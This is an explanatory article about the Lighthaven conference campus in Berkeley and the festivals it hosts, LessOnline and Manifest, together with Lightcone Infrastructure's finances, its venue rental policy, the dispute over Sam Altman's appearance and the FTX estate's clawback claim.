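# LessOnline, Manifest and other gatherings at Lighthaven in Berkeley

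## Lighthaven: the venue, its owner and the events it hosts

Lighthaven is a conference campus in Berkeley, California, on the site of a former hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Oliver Habryka, opened it to outside bookings in 2023. Lightcone also runs the web forum LessWrong. The campus's best-known gatherings are two annual festivals, LessOnline, for people who write and read blogs, and Manifest, for people interested in forecasting. For the rest of the year it hosts research programmes, workshops, conferences and the occasional party. In 2024 there was a public dispute over the campus's funding and some of the speakers at Manifest.

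Many visitors belong to the rationalist community, the people and groups around LessWrong and related blogs. They share an interest in the risks of artificial intelligence and in sound reasoning, such as how to weigh evidence and notice one's own biases. Many of them think that future AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction, and they call the work of preventing this AI safety. LessWrong's wiki describes Lighthaven as key in-person infrastructure for the rationality and AI safety communities.

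Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It overlaps with the rationalist community in people, donors and causes, though relations are not always warm. When Lightcone first advertised its rooms on the EA movement's forum, one commenter said Lightcone had recently been critical of EA's direction.

A prediction market lets people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. If a share that pays $1 in the event of rain sells for 30 cents, the traders put the chance of rain at about 30%. Markets can also estimate quantities, as in Lightcone Infrastructure's *How much revenue will Lightcone make from renting out the Lighthaven property*, which Lightcone's staff promised to settle by adding up a year of invoices from October 2023. That market ran on Manifold, the prediction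 market site that hosts Manifest together with the grant programme Manifund.

### The campus

Until 2021, Lightcone worked mostly on software. In interviews, LessWrong's users repeatedly said they struggled to find collaborators and get good feedback in person, and the end of the pandemic lockdowns looked like a chance to help. After a trial with rented offices in downtown Berkeley, the organisation bought the Rose Garden Inn for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on renovation, as Habryka recounts in Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). The hotel was not on the market. According to *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 LessWrong post on whether Washington could support a similar venue, Lightcone found candidates by scrolling through satellite pictures of the East Bay and then approached the owners. The inn had commercial zoning, a hotel licence and a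 history of events, so the new owners did not need a city council vote on a change of use.

The campus has roughly 30,000 square feet of floor space, about half of it public. Lightcone Infrastructure listed seven buildings in its 2023 opening announcement. The Bayes House has nine bedrooms and a room for sessions of 60. The Den combines offices with four secluded bedrooms, and the Guesthouse, a block away, has ten more. In total, the venue has about 40 bedrooms and 80 beds, so a fair share of the guests at a mid-sized conference can stay there.

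Habryka designed Lighthaven for conversations among two to six people. It is full of nooks, indoors and out, that comfortably hold about eight people at most. In an ordinary conference centre, people talk standing in hallways, where nothing limits the size of a group, so a good conversation soon draws an audience of twenty. When a nook fills up, latecomers start another conversation nearby. Habryka took much of this approach from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* catalogues the features that make buildings and towns pleasant to use.

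Visitors rated the venue 9.4 out of 10 on average at conferences where Lightcone managed to include a question about it. The rating measures satisfaction among people who chose to come. It doesn't show whether they talked in smaller groups or to better effect than they would have elsewhere. The layout also limits big events, which depend on the gardens and therefore on Berkeley's mild weather. A visitor commenting on *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* noted that the largest indoor room was only just big enough for Manifest, whose organisers set up a video feed outside.

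The long-term plan was for some visitors to stay. Habryka compares this to a river with a shore, where weekend guests and programme fellows flow through and the people who settle become a lasting community of researchers. In late 2024, six people had this kind of permanent support on campus. Habryka thought it would take another two or three years to tell whether any of this was improving the research and writing on LessWrong.

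### Whose events they are

Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025 that outside organisations had put on almost all of that year's events at Lighthaven, with Lightcone supplying the space and some help with operations. Lightcone organised two itself, LessOnline and a writing residency called Inkhaven. Manifest is run by a client with close ties to Lightcone. Austin Chen of Manifold got the idea for the festival while walking around the campus during a meetup, and Habryka then guided the inexperienced team through layout, catering and security. Chen's team has since organised The Curve, a conference on AI.

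The largest client by revenue was MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It booked the campus for a total of five months in 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's income. The Roots of Progress Institute organises the Progress Conference, which covers economic and technological progress and draws an audience from well outside the rationalist community. Lighthaven's description of itself also mentions Eleos ConCon, a conference on AI consciousness at which the philosopher David Chalmers spoke, and SPARC, which teaches applied rationality to talented high school students. Smaller bookings have included a Topos Institute workshop called "Finding the Right Abstractions".

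For Inkhaven, in November 2025, forty-one writers paid to live on the campus for the month and publish a blog post every day. Each brought in between $2,000 and $4,000, about half needed financial assistance, and sponsors added about $75,000. Lightcone estimates it lost about $50,000 on the month, mainly because it could not rent the rooms to anyone else. Ratings were mostly high, and a large majority of residents said they would like to return.

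Inkhaven's writers produced about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong in November, or 28%. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's, and they wrote 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts. Lightcone infers that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as another to reach the top 20. But about 5% of Inkhaven posts (11 of 212) did so, compared with under 2% of the others (9 of 536), so the ratio is closer to three.

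Karma is the sum of readers' votes for and against a post, with established users' votes weighted more heavily. It is decent evidence of what LessWrong's regulars enjoyed that month, but weak evidence of whether a post is true or whether anyone will want to read it in a year. The comparison also doesn't test the residency's effect, because people who pay to spend a month writing were probably better or keener writers to begin with. Forty-one people posting daily for thirty days would write about 1,230 posts, of which LessWrong got roughly a sixth. If the residents sent it their better pieces, the average would rise for that reason alone. They also lived together, among friendly readers with LessWrong accounts, which may have raised their karma.

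Another objection to counting posts at all comes from a critic whom Lightcone quotes in the same fundraising appeal. The critic argues that more writing on LessWrong is no gain if it would otherwise have appeared on the writers' own blogs, where more outsiders might have found it. Inkhaven's figures cannot settle that. The writers presumably published more than they otherwise would have, but how much of the extra writing was worth having is a matter of taste, and Lightcone views it favourably.

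### Ownership and accounts

Lightcone Infrastructure was once a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, and later became a separate charity. It owns Lighthaven LLC, the company that owns the property. A philanthropist holds the $20 million mortgage, which is larger than the purchase price because it also paid for part of the renovation. The loan is interest-only at 5%, so Lightcone owes $1 million a year and its payments don't reduce the debt.

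Habryka did not at first expect the venue to pay for itself. The table compares the forecasts with the results Lightcone later reported, in millions of dollars. Lightcone reported the 2024 results shortly before the end of that year.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Upkeep, staff and taxes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
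| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Demand and costs both exceeded the forecast in both years. In late 2024 Habryka expected upkeep to stay flat while revenue grew, because he thought some of that year's expenses would not recur. But upkeep rose by about $1 million in 2025, which cancelled out the gains from better-than-expected bookings. About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will get back the tax it paid in the meantime, and the 2025 shortfall will nearly disappear.

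*Lighthaven DC* puts revenue for the same year at $3.25 million and the operating profit from events and hotel stays at roughly $850,000, which would leave only $150,000 of the interest uncovered. Lightcone's own figures put the surplus before interest at about $600,000. *Lighthaven DC* may have left out the property tax, which would explain most of the difference. By either account, the venue needed much less in donations in 2025 than the $800,000 it needed in 2024.

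Lighthaven's prices vary by client. The 2023 announcement quoted $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, with large discounts, or no charge at all, for projects that Lightcone thought good for the world. Lightcone later used a formula with organisations it already knew. The client named the most it would pay, Lightcone estimated its own cost for the event, and the price was set halfway between the two. A client willing to pay $60,000 for an event that cost Lightcone $30,000 would pay $45,000.

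Those proportions are close to the real average, since clients valued their events at about twice Lightcone's cost. Habryka used this to estimate what the venue is worth. If clients get $60,000 of value for every $45,000 they pay, total value is about 1.33 times revenue, or some $3.7 million on an expected $2.8 million. This estimate could be too low, because clients who understate the most they would pay get a lower bill. It could also be too high, because the formula covered groups with existing ties to Lightcone, and strangers may value the venue less. Much of the money also comes from donors to the client organisations, so Habryka accepts that the calculation should persuade only people who already think those organisations are worth funding.

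At the end of 2025, Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank. It had spent $3.1 million of donations during the year: $400,000 on Lighthaven, about $1.7 million on LessWrong and other projects, and $1 million on the deferred 2024 interest payment. Habryka told readers that Lightcone would expect to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million in donations and firm pledges. With $1.4 million, he said, it could survive by mortgaging a building it owns next door, and with $2 million it could carry on as before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with existential risk, offered to add 12.5% to donations, half the rate Lightcone had applied for, because of an arrangement that followed Lightcone's settlement with the estate of the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX.

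By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 raised toward a goal of $2 million. That was $57,000 above the level at which Habryka had expected to sell Lighthaven, and the venue stayed open. The total was still well short of the amount needed for business as usual, although it may leave out gifts that arrived by other routes.

However, its biggest customer, MATS, was moving to a space of its own. Habryka expected the loss to hurt in 2026 but thought the venue might gain in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client. In February 2026 Habryka joined the commercial booking site Tagvenue, where the listing *Aumann Hall at Lighthaven* offers space from $150 per person per day and allows weddings. *Lighthaven DC* reports that the company projected revenue of $3.5 million for 2026, enough to cover the interest in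 full, but that autumn bookings were sparse.

### Who may rent it

From the start, Lightcone was willing to accept almost anyone as a paying customer. Under the 2023 announcement, a staff member wrote that they were happy to trade with anyone "regardless of worldview", and that agreement mattered mostly for deciding which events to subsidise. On this view, a full-price booking is not an endorsement of the client or the client's guests, though a discount comes closer to being one.

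The hardest test of the policy came in October 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at the Progress Conference at Lighthaven. To people who believe that companies like OpenAI endanger everyone's life, this was a strange use of a campus that donors had paid to keep open. Samin (2025) made the case in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* on 2 November, at the start of Inkhaven, in which Samin was taking part. The post is now titled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*.

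Samin's complaint went beyond the one speaker. According to Samin, Habryka had said that Lightcone would let AI companies use the venue, perhaps at a higher price, even to recruit staff to build more capable systems. But Lighthaven is dedicated, according to its website, to events that improve "humanity's long-term trajectory", and people had donated because they understood that to be its purpose. Samin would not donate to a very nice Marriott that sometimes hosted an EA conference and would also host an AI company, and did not see why Lighthaven should be different. Samin wrote that some friends now regretted their donations and, when pressed, said there were two.

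Habryka replied that the description was technically right but missed the point, which was the size of the surcharge. He said an AI company might pay three or four times the usual cost of such an event, or more, and the proceeds could cover much of Lightcone's running costs for many months. At a high enough price, he argued, the company would lose more than it gained, so even a committed opponent of the AI companies should welcome the booking.

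One commenter pointed out that a company that agrees to the price presumably believes it is coming out ahead. Habryka did not really dispute this. The commitment was only that some price exists for almost any event, and Habryka guessed that both sides would in fact agree at some prices. That weakens the first defence considerably. The remaining argument is a bet that Lightcone would do more good with the money than the company would do harm with the event, and a donor can reasonably reject that bet. Habryka was confident that most donors would accept such a trade, and invited Samin to survey them.

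Altman's appearance raised a different question because OpenAI had not rented the venue. A client ran the conference and chose the speaker. Habryka said it was good to invite people like Altman to events like the Progress Conference, and did not defend the invitation on financial grounds. In Habryka's view, Lighthaven should bring about conversations with many people whom Habryka considers to be doing harm, and anyone who thinks that is always wrong has a real reason to oppose the venue. A commenter who had assumed that Lightcone merely failed to object to the invitation thought worse of it on learning that Habryka approved. The commenter argued that guests at such a conference assume one another's good faith, and that Altman had forfeited that trust.

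LessWrong's readers voted heavily against Samin's post, which at one point stood at −60 karma. The votes are weak evidence of what readers thought of the rental policy, because much of the post concerned a private quarrel over whether Habryka should have promised not to use a piece of information against a third party, and because Habryka called many of the post's claims false and urged readers in the comments to vote it down.

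Samin later added that Lightcone had banned them from Lighthaven and put their name on a list it shares with event organisers, while some open opponents of the community still came to events there. Lightcone will quote a price for almost any event, but if Samin is right, it still controls which individuals may attend.

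## LessOnline and Manifest, 2023 to 2026: programmes, guests and attendance

Manifest is the older of the two festivals. Manifold ran the first one in September 2023, then approached Lightcone about returning the next June, with an informal week before or after it. Lightcone decided to hold a related festival the weekend before, which became LessOnline, and the days in between became Summer Camp. An organiser at Lightcone Infrastructure explained this three weeks before the first LessOnline. The two festivals have taken place at Lighthaven on consecutive weekends every summer since.

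The figures below come from the organisers. "Planned" marks a number they gave before the event.

| Festival | Dates | Weekend ticket | Attendance | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest 2023 | 22–24 September | – | 250 | median 10 |
| LessOnline 2024 | 31 May–2 June | $400, later $500 | about 400 | mean 8.7 |
| Manifest 2024 | 7–9 June | – | 500–700 (planned) | – |
| LessOnline 2025 | 30 May–1 June | $450 (early price) | over 600 | mean 8.5 |
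| Manifest 2025 | 6–8 June | – | – | – |
| LessOnline 2026 | 5–7 June | $550, later $675 | – | – |
| Manifest 2026 | 12–14 June | – | 500–650 (planned) | – |

The attendance total for LessOnline 2024 is an estimate. According to LessOnline, the organisers sold over 300 tickets and invited more than 100 writers free of charge, most of whom came. Half the attendees were from California. When the organisers announced the 2025 edition, a Manifold market forecast 577 attendees, and Lightcone Infrastructure later counted over 600, a record for the venue. The first LessOnline barely broke even, which Lightcone blames on some basic mistakes. The second made between $50,000 and $100,000 and took about half as much of the core team's time.

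The price of the cheapest standard ticket to LessOnline has risen by more than a third in two years. LessOnline (2026) also advertised an all-access ticket to both of that year's festivals and Summer Camp for $1,250, rising to $1,500.

### How LessOnline works

LessOnline is billed as "a festival of writers who are wrong on the internet", with a footnote saying that they are striving to be less so. The organiser who explained the event in 2024 thought the name was a mistake because it suggests a conference for LessWrong. Lightcone wanted something closer to a family reunion for the economics, science and atheism blogs that surrounded LessWrong when it began, and for writers who had since come to the same questions by other routes. The organiser was pleased that the guests included Andy Matuschak, who develops software to help people think and had never been closely involved with LessWrong.

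Writers attend LessOnline for free, while their readers buy tickets. In 2024 a ticket cost $400 minus the buyer's LessWrong karma in cents, according to LessOnline's announcement that spring. A user with 5,000 karma therefore paid $350, and one with 40,000 would have paid nothing. The guests are much of the reason to buy a ticket, so some people looked closely at the guest list. The 2024 website listed both writers who had confirmed and writers who had only been invited, in different colours. One of the confirmed writers called this "mildly manipulative", though nearly everyone who answered an informal poll found the list clear.

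Ben Pace of Lightcone has offered tickets at a reduced price of $350 to volunteers who work three four-hour shifts over the weekend, with a full refund afterwards for those who find even that price too high. Children aged 13 and under need no ticket.

Most of the programme is an "unconference", in which attendees sign up for a room and a time and run whatever they like. In 2024 they ran sessions on editing, AI alignment, deception games and the genetic enhancement of children. The favourite people named most often was a dance party with the Fooming Shoggoths, a band whose songs come from AI music software. For 2025 the organisers chose the theme "Original Seeing", after a passage in *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* about looking at a thing for oneself before writing about it. They encouraged people to work it into their sessions but said the festival would otherwise be much the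 same, with more people.

Lightcone has tried several ways of helping strangers meet. Big conferences often use an app called Swapcard to book short meetings, but the organiser disliked the "ruthless efficiency" of a day of back-to-back half-hours. LessOnline instead used a shared document in which people wrote down the questions on their minds, and others commented or asked to talk. Trouble finding people for one-to-one conversations was still among the main complaints that year, along with crowding, and one respondent wanted a more complete and accessible version of the document. By 2026, according to *LessOnline 2026* (nomagicpill, 2026), the festival had a social media app with a built-in language model that helped people find others like themselves.

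Summer Camp has less structure. The organisers supply rooms, food and beds, and people work on their own projects by day and talk around fires at night. More than 100 people bought tickets for the first one, and Lightcone expected 20 to 30 to live on campus that week. The trader Ricki Heicklen was considering teaching a course on making profitable trades. Manifold (2024) described the ten days as an experiment, on the theory that people who keep running into each other are more likely to become friends or collaborators than people who share one weekend. There are no published figures to test that theory.

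### How Manifest works

Until a month before the first Manifest, Austin Chen and a college freshman, Saul Munn, were planning it in their spare time. In Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, Chen estimates that about 70% of the preparation time went on contacting people and pleading with them to come. Many of those invited were writers whose work Chen read obsessively. Others were acquaintances who knew nothing about forecasting but whom Chen thought the rest should meet. The aim was an event halfway between EA Global, the EA movement's main conference, and Vibecamp, a much looser festival. Chen left much of the programme to attendees because attendee-run sessions had been so good at an earlier event, Future Forum.

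Manifold described a sample day in its 2023 announcement. The morning began with a conversation with Robin Hanson, an economist known for early work on prediction markets. After lunch came an "estimathon", a contest to estimate quantities that nobody knows offhand, then a round of quick introductions and a panel of forecasting company founders. A workshop taught how to write good forecasting questions, and the day ended with a murder mystery whose players bet on the solution. Students and employees of forecasting organisations got in free.

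The festival opens to the public on the Friday evening for a night market. Past stalls have sold crafts, food and fortunes, and people have swapped skills or looked for work. One section resembled a poster session at a scientific conference, "without the standards", and another sold the naming rights to a baby's middle name. In 2026 a free career fair ran alongside the market.

Attendees also bet on events at the festival itself, using Manifold's play money, mana. When Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, whose report Manifold excerpted, arrived in 2023, a market put the chance of an orgy at 28%. The price rose to 47% the next day and to 100% on the third, after one had taken place. Unlike in a market on rain, some traders know the plans and can even help bring the event about, so a rising price may reflect spreading news of the plans rather than good forecasting. The organisers seem untroubled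 by this, as Manifest (2024) listed insider trading among the first year's amusements.

For the 2025 festival, Manifest (2025) listed sixteen notable guests who had said they were coming, and invited visitors to bet on whether each would attend. Fourteen stand at 100%, including the election forecaster Nate Silver. The other two, the author Michael Lewis and Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of the prediction market Kalshi, stand at 0%. These look like final prices from after the festival, so they show who attended but not whether traders expected the two absences. Another 35 names appear without percentages under the heading "Plus good odds on". Some of those people did speak, but being listed there doesn't prove that someone attended.

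The two festivals share many of their guests:

- Rationalist writers have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz.
- Hanson, Scott Sumner and Noah Smith are economists who also blog.
- David Shor, like Silver, works on political forecasting.
- Company founders have included Stephen Grugett of Manifold and Chris Best of Substack, the newsletter service.
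- People who work on AI or its risks have included Joe Carlsmith, Nate Soares and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic.
- The philosopher Agnes Callard and Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance, are harder to place.

Chen and Munn deliberately invite people from outside forecasting. Munn argues that prediction markets are useless without something to predict, so the field needs people who know about other things. This explains the programme's variety, but it provides no rule for choosing which outsiders to invite, and some of those choices caused trouble.

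Manifest's *Schedule* for 2025 included sessions by Hanson, Noah Sternig and Ric Best of the trading firm Susquehanna. Hanson asked whether futarchy could fix culture. Under his proposal, people would vote on what they want and use prediction markets to choose the policies that would achieve it. Sternig gave an inside account of Kalshi's decisions during the 2024 American election, and Best explained how to make markets on a large scale, which means standing ready to buy and sell so that others can always trade. Manifest later listed other 2025 events, including a panel on AI and writing, a poker tournament with former professionals, and a discussion of whether trading and gambling had gone too far in the United States.

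### From too little demand to too much

That last question has become more pressing. Prediction markets were still a small business when an economist wrote about the 2024 festival in *Woodstock for Nerds*. The economist was leading a session on academic research when Hanson walked in, and from then on everyone wanted to question Hanson instead. Hanson thought the field's biggest problem was working out why demand for prediction markets was so low.

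The people running the markets were fairly frank. Lopes Lara said that only about ten of Kalshi's traders earned enough to do it full time, and that the federal regulator had approved everything the company submitted except contracts on elections. Manifold's play-money markets had done surprisingly well against real-money ones in the 2022 midterms. Grugett, who had lost mana betting that a rival, Polymarket, would be more accurate, admitted that Manifold might have been lucky. The economist thought the weekend was more fun and more informative than another academic conference would have been.

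WIRED's report from that year's Manifest, *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It*, describes people who had spent years hoping that prediction markets would catch on and who, by June 2026, found them popular but full of sports bets. Since July 2024, sport had made up roughly 80% of the trading on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket. Both companies had sponsored Manifest in 2025, Polymarket as the headline sponsor. Neither sponsored it in 2026, and neither would tell the reporter why.

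Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, called sports betting "degenerate gambling" and the apps predatory. David Bensoussan, who has made $1.6 million from trading, did not see how betting on sport informed the public, but thought a market on Israel or Iran might help an official decide what to do. Michael Fischer, whose company runs markets on whether drug trials will succeed, made the same case for those markets.

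Kalshi replied that it works like a stock exchange. Its customers trade with one another and not against a house, so the company doesn't win when they lose. That difference is real, but it doesn't address Schwarz's worry about addiction. One trader's gain is still another's loss, and someone has to be on the other side of Bensoussan's $1.6 million. Schwarz suggested that a perfect world might ban sports gambling and keep the other markets. This would remove most of Kalshi's trading, and nobody yet knows whether the contracts that Manifest's regulars admire could support a business of that size alone.

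The reporter found the crowd heavily male but otherwise eclectic. The programme included talks on markets alongside sessions on whether AI will kill everyone and on how to improve one's sex life. Furries had a meetup, and there were watch parties for the World Cup and the NBA finals, though the reporter met nobody who had bet on either. Manifold's users bet on whether Caroline Ellison, who used to run the trading firm tied to the crypto exchange FTX, would attend, and she did.

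### Visitors at LessOnline

The best-known account of LessOnline is *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a week after the 2025 edition. Aaronson held a public conversation with Soares about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, and took questions on quantum computing. For Aaronson, though, the point of the weekend was the conversation among hundreds of people that went on around the sessions from morning until late at night. At the opening, the organisers had told everyone to skip as many sessions as possible, partly because small groups were better and the rooms were too small.

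In one of those conversations, Aaronson argued with Alexander, Carlsmith and others about consciousness. Nobody can copy a living brain or rerun it from an earlier point, as people do with computer programs. Aaronson thinks the reason may be physical. Quantum mechanics forbids perfectly copying an unknown state, and chaotic activity in the brain may magnify tiny details that can't be copied for this reason. Aaronson suspects that this is a clue to free will and consciousness. The others disagreed. Aaronson had picked the argument partly to show some independence on the day of joining.

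Aaronson had kept his distance from the rationalists for years, in part because they seemed to him somewhat like a cult with Yudkowsky as its guru. At Lighthaven, he saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else. He also didn't find the far-right politics that critics attribute to the community; the closest thing he found was a session on how moderate Democrats could win elections. His account is useful because he arrived with doubts, but it covers only one person's experience of one weekend, and LessOnline's crowd differs from Manifest's.

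Aaronson was also describing the event as a celebrity, who could hardly walk five feet before someone read his name badge and asked him a question. Less famous visitors had to make more effort to meet people. In 2024 one respondent to the organisers' survey found it hard to break into conversations, and another had fewer good conversations than expected because so many of the people were strangers. Some visitors had an easier start. One, who later wrote *Reflections on Less Online*, had crossed the country without knowing anyone, and was invited on the way to breakfast to join five people at a courtyard table in a game of Zendo, in which players try to work out a hidden rule from examples. That invitation was enough to make the trip worthwhile.

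nomagicpill has been to at least two editions. At the 2025 one it was easy to approach anyone, often because their job came up only after half an hour's talk. nomagicpill exchanged phone numbers and gained followers but made no lasting friends, while suspecting that a handful of others had. A year later the rooms were often packed, and AI was a subject nobody could get away from. People's excitement about it was weaker than their fear of how fast it was moving, and nomagicpill left with a stronger sense of foreboding than any earlier event had produced. The same account lists conversations about pork farming, lucid dreaming, life insurance and whether to pat people on the back when hugging them.

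Visitors complain about crowding every year. After 2024 the organisers said they expected it to improve, and they had finished renovating another building, which added rooms. But they also let in about 50% more people. Visitors mostly praise the conversations outside the sessions, so a full room may not spoil their weekend, but it is worse for someone who has paid $550 to hear a particular writer.

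### What the ratings measure

Of the 600-odd people at LessOnline 2025, 360 filled in the feedback form. On average, they rated the event 8.5 out of 10 and the venue 9.1. Lightcone also reported a net promoter score of 37. This score is based on how likely people say they are to recommend something, on a scale from 0 to 10. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.

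About 240 people didn't answer. If they would have rated the event 7 on average, the mean for all attendees would be about 7.9, and if they would have rated it 6, the mean would be 7.5. There is no evidence that they were less happy, since some people never fill in forms, but they may well include people who left early or felt out of place. Even with a mean of 7.5, most attendees probably had a good time.

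Manifest's median rating of 10 can't be compared with LessOnline's mean ratings. Manifold received 152 forms from about 250 attendees. For the median to be 10, at least 77 people, or about 31% of attendees, must have given the festival a 10. If the other 75 had all given it a 6, the median would still be 10, but the mean would be 8.0, lower than either of LessOnline's.

Testimonials are even weaker evidence, because the organisers choose which to publish. Manifest's websites include only praise. LessOnline was more candid, publishing about fifteen answers each on the best and worst things about its first year. But the form asked for both, so the even split doesn't indicate how many people were unhappy.

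After the first LessOnline, 75% of survey respondents said they would come again and 23% said maybe. Ticket purchases are harder to fake than survey answers. When the organisers emailed the 2024 attendees about the 2025 festival, 50 of them, or about one in eight, bought tickets before the website was up. This suggests that a core of visitors liked the festival enough to pay for it twice. No survey reached the people who looked at the price or the guest list and stayed at home.

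## The Guardian's 2024 report and the FTX money

On 16 June 2024, a week after that year's Manifest ended, the *Guardian* published an article about Lighthaven by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston. The headline was "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". Bankman-Fried founded FTX, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. This account relies on people who described or quoted the article, several of whom were angry about it.

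Wilson and Winston claimed that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to people linked to scientific racism, and that FTX money had helped to buy the venue. Either claim could be true without the other, but readers easily conflated them. Three days later, Keenan (2024) retold the story under the title *FTX Trustees Accuse Sam Bankman-Fried Of Funding A Group With Racist Ties*. But the trustees were suing to recover money, and the Guardian had raised the racist ties.

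### What the FTX estate alleged

The administrators of a bankrupt company collect what they can for its creditors, who in FTX's case were largely its customers. A clawback is a claim for money the company paid out before it failed. American bankruptcy law lets administrators recover a payment made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company made it to cheat its creditors, or was insolvent and got too little in return. Lawyers call this a fraudulent transfer, but any fraud is the payer's, and the recipient may have done nothing wrong. Charities are badly exposed because a donor gets little or nothing of financial value in return, and a charity can owe the money even after spending it as the donor wanted.

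The FTX estate filed its complaint in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). It sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR); Lightcone Infrastructure, then still a CFAR project; Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, which owned the hotel; and FTX's own charitable foundation.

A complaint sets out a plaintiff's allegations before they have questioned the defendants under oath or gone through their records, and before a judge has decided whether any of the allegations are true. Courts can punish lawyers who make things up, so a complaint from a serious law firm is better evidence than a rumour. Some parts can still be more reliable than others. The estate could read the dates and amounts of payments from FTX's records, but it had to guess what the recipients did with the money afterwards.

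The payments all date from 2022:

| Date | Amount | Purpose, according to the estate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2 million | Grant |
| 13 July and 18 August | $500,000 each | Deposit on the hotel, as a loan |
| 3 October | $1.5 million, in ten transfers | General support for Lightcone |
| 8 July and 20 September | about $400,000 together | – |

The last amount is the total of $4.9 million minus the others. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) describes the $1 million deposit as additional to that total, which would make the claim almost $6 million. This looks like a misreading. Protos counts 14 transfers after March, which matches the sum of ten for the October grant, two for the deposit and one on each of the other two dates. The deposit therefore seems to be part of the $4.9 million, which leaves $3.9 million in grants.

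Habryka puts the grants at around $4 million, almost exactly the other side's figure for what FTX had paid. The two sides disagreed about what the money was for and whether Lightcone ever had the deposit.

### Whether FTX money bought the hotel

FTX sent the deposit to a title company, which holds a buyer's money in escrow until a sale closes. The estate said it had no record of the deposit being repaid. Habryka agrees that FTX covered the deposit and doesn't claim that FTX got it back. He says the title company was due to return the money around the time the sale closed on 4 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, and the title company couldn't reach the FTX subsidiary that had sent the money. After a few weeks it asked Lightcone for advice, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had.

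One commenter on the EA Forum found this odd, since escrow in California usually takes a month or two and the money had been there for well over a year. Habryka was confused and frustrated by it too. He told the forum that the money was "just sitting with the title company somewhere", but Protos quotes him telling the news site SFGate that this was a guess and that he didn't know.

If he guessed right, none of the deposit reached the seller, and Habryka's statement that "No FTX funds were used in the purchase of Lighthaven" is literally true of the deposit. But buyers use deposits to persuade sellers to hold a property, and FTX provided this one, so FTX helped Lightcone get the hotel even if none of its money paid for it. Lightcone Infrastructure later told donors that FTX "never gave us money directly for Lighthaven", though it had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. That is fair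 only if lending a deposit doesn't count as giving money.

The estate also alleged "upon information and belief", meaning that it suspected this but couldn't yet prove it, that a material portion of the October grant had gone towards buying and renovating the hotel. But in the same complaint, the estate identified the $20 million mortgage as a loan from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The loan exceeded the hotel's $16.5 million price, which is a reason to doubt that the grant helped pay for the purchase.

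A LessWrong user had already come across the lender in county property records and asked about it in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*. The user had also found Slimrock on a list of FTX's creditors, which means that FTX owed Slimrock money. This isn't evidence that the money Slimrock lent Lightcone came from FTX.

It is harder to rule out that FTX money helped pay for the renovation. The work cost about $6 million and the loan could cover $3.5 million, so about $2.5 million must have come from elsewhere. Habryka says that by the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent almost all the grant money on the work FTX wanted to support, mostly its downtown offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. However, the $1.5 million grant arrived only 39 days before the bankruptcy. Lightcone describes itself as an $8 million-a-year organisation before its 2023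 cuts, and at that rate it would have spent about $850,000 in 39 days.

In a longer explanation, Habryka says the money had by then been spent or committed in contracts. Lightcone finished paying for the renovation in early 2023 and had nothing left. Since the October grant was for general support, Lightcone could properly have used some of it to pay builders. Even if it didn't, a grant that pays for salaries frees other money for building work. It is therefore plausible but unproven that FTX grants helped with the renovation, while the case that they helped with the purchase is weak.

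### The mistakes and the corrections

Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) has the most complete list of the article's mistakes. Its writer had attended the festival and called the article "truly lamentable journalism". Four of the five items come from a Twitter thread by Habryka, and the first concerns the money used to buy the hotel. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper thought even cursory fact-checking should have caught that one. But Wilson and Winston hadn't invented it; the estate had alleged that Lightcone bought the hotel "in part using funds received from FTX Foundation".

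The *Guardian* also named Habryka as the registered agent of Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, the person who accepts the company's legal papers. Habryka said this was wrong. The *Guardian* gave the company's owner as Lightcone Infrastructure, when it was CFAR. The second mistake is easy to understand, because there were two Lightcones. One was the working organisation, a project inside CFAR. The other was Lightcone Infrastructure Inc., a corporation that Habryka had set up in 2022 for future projects and that had done nothing except receive a $50 deposit. The estate sued the corporation. Protos made a similar mistake, naming Lightcone as the hotel's owner near the top of its report and CFAR as the owner of the property company further down. Lightcone now owns the property company, so the *Guardian*'s version would be closer to the truth today.

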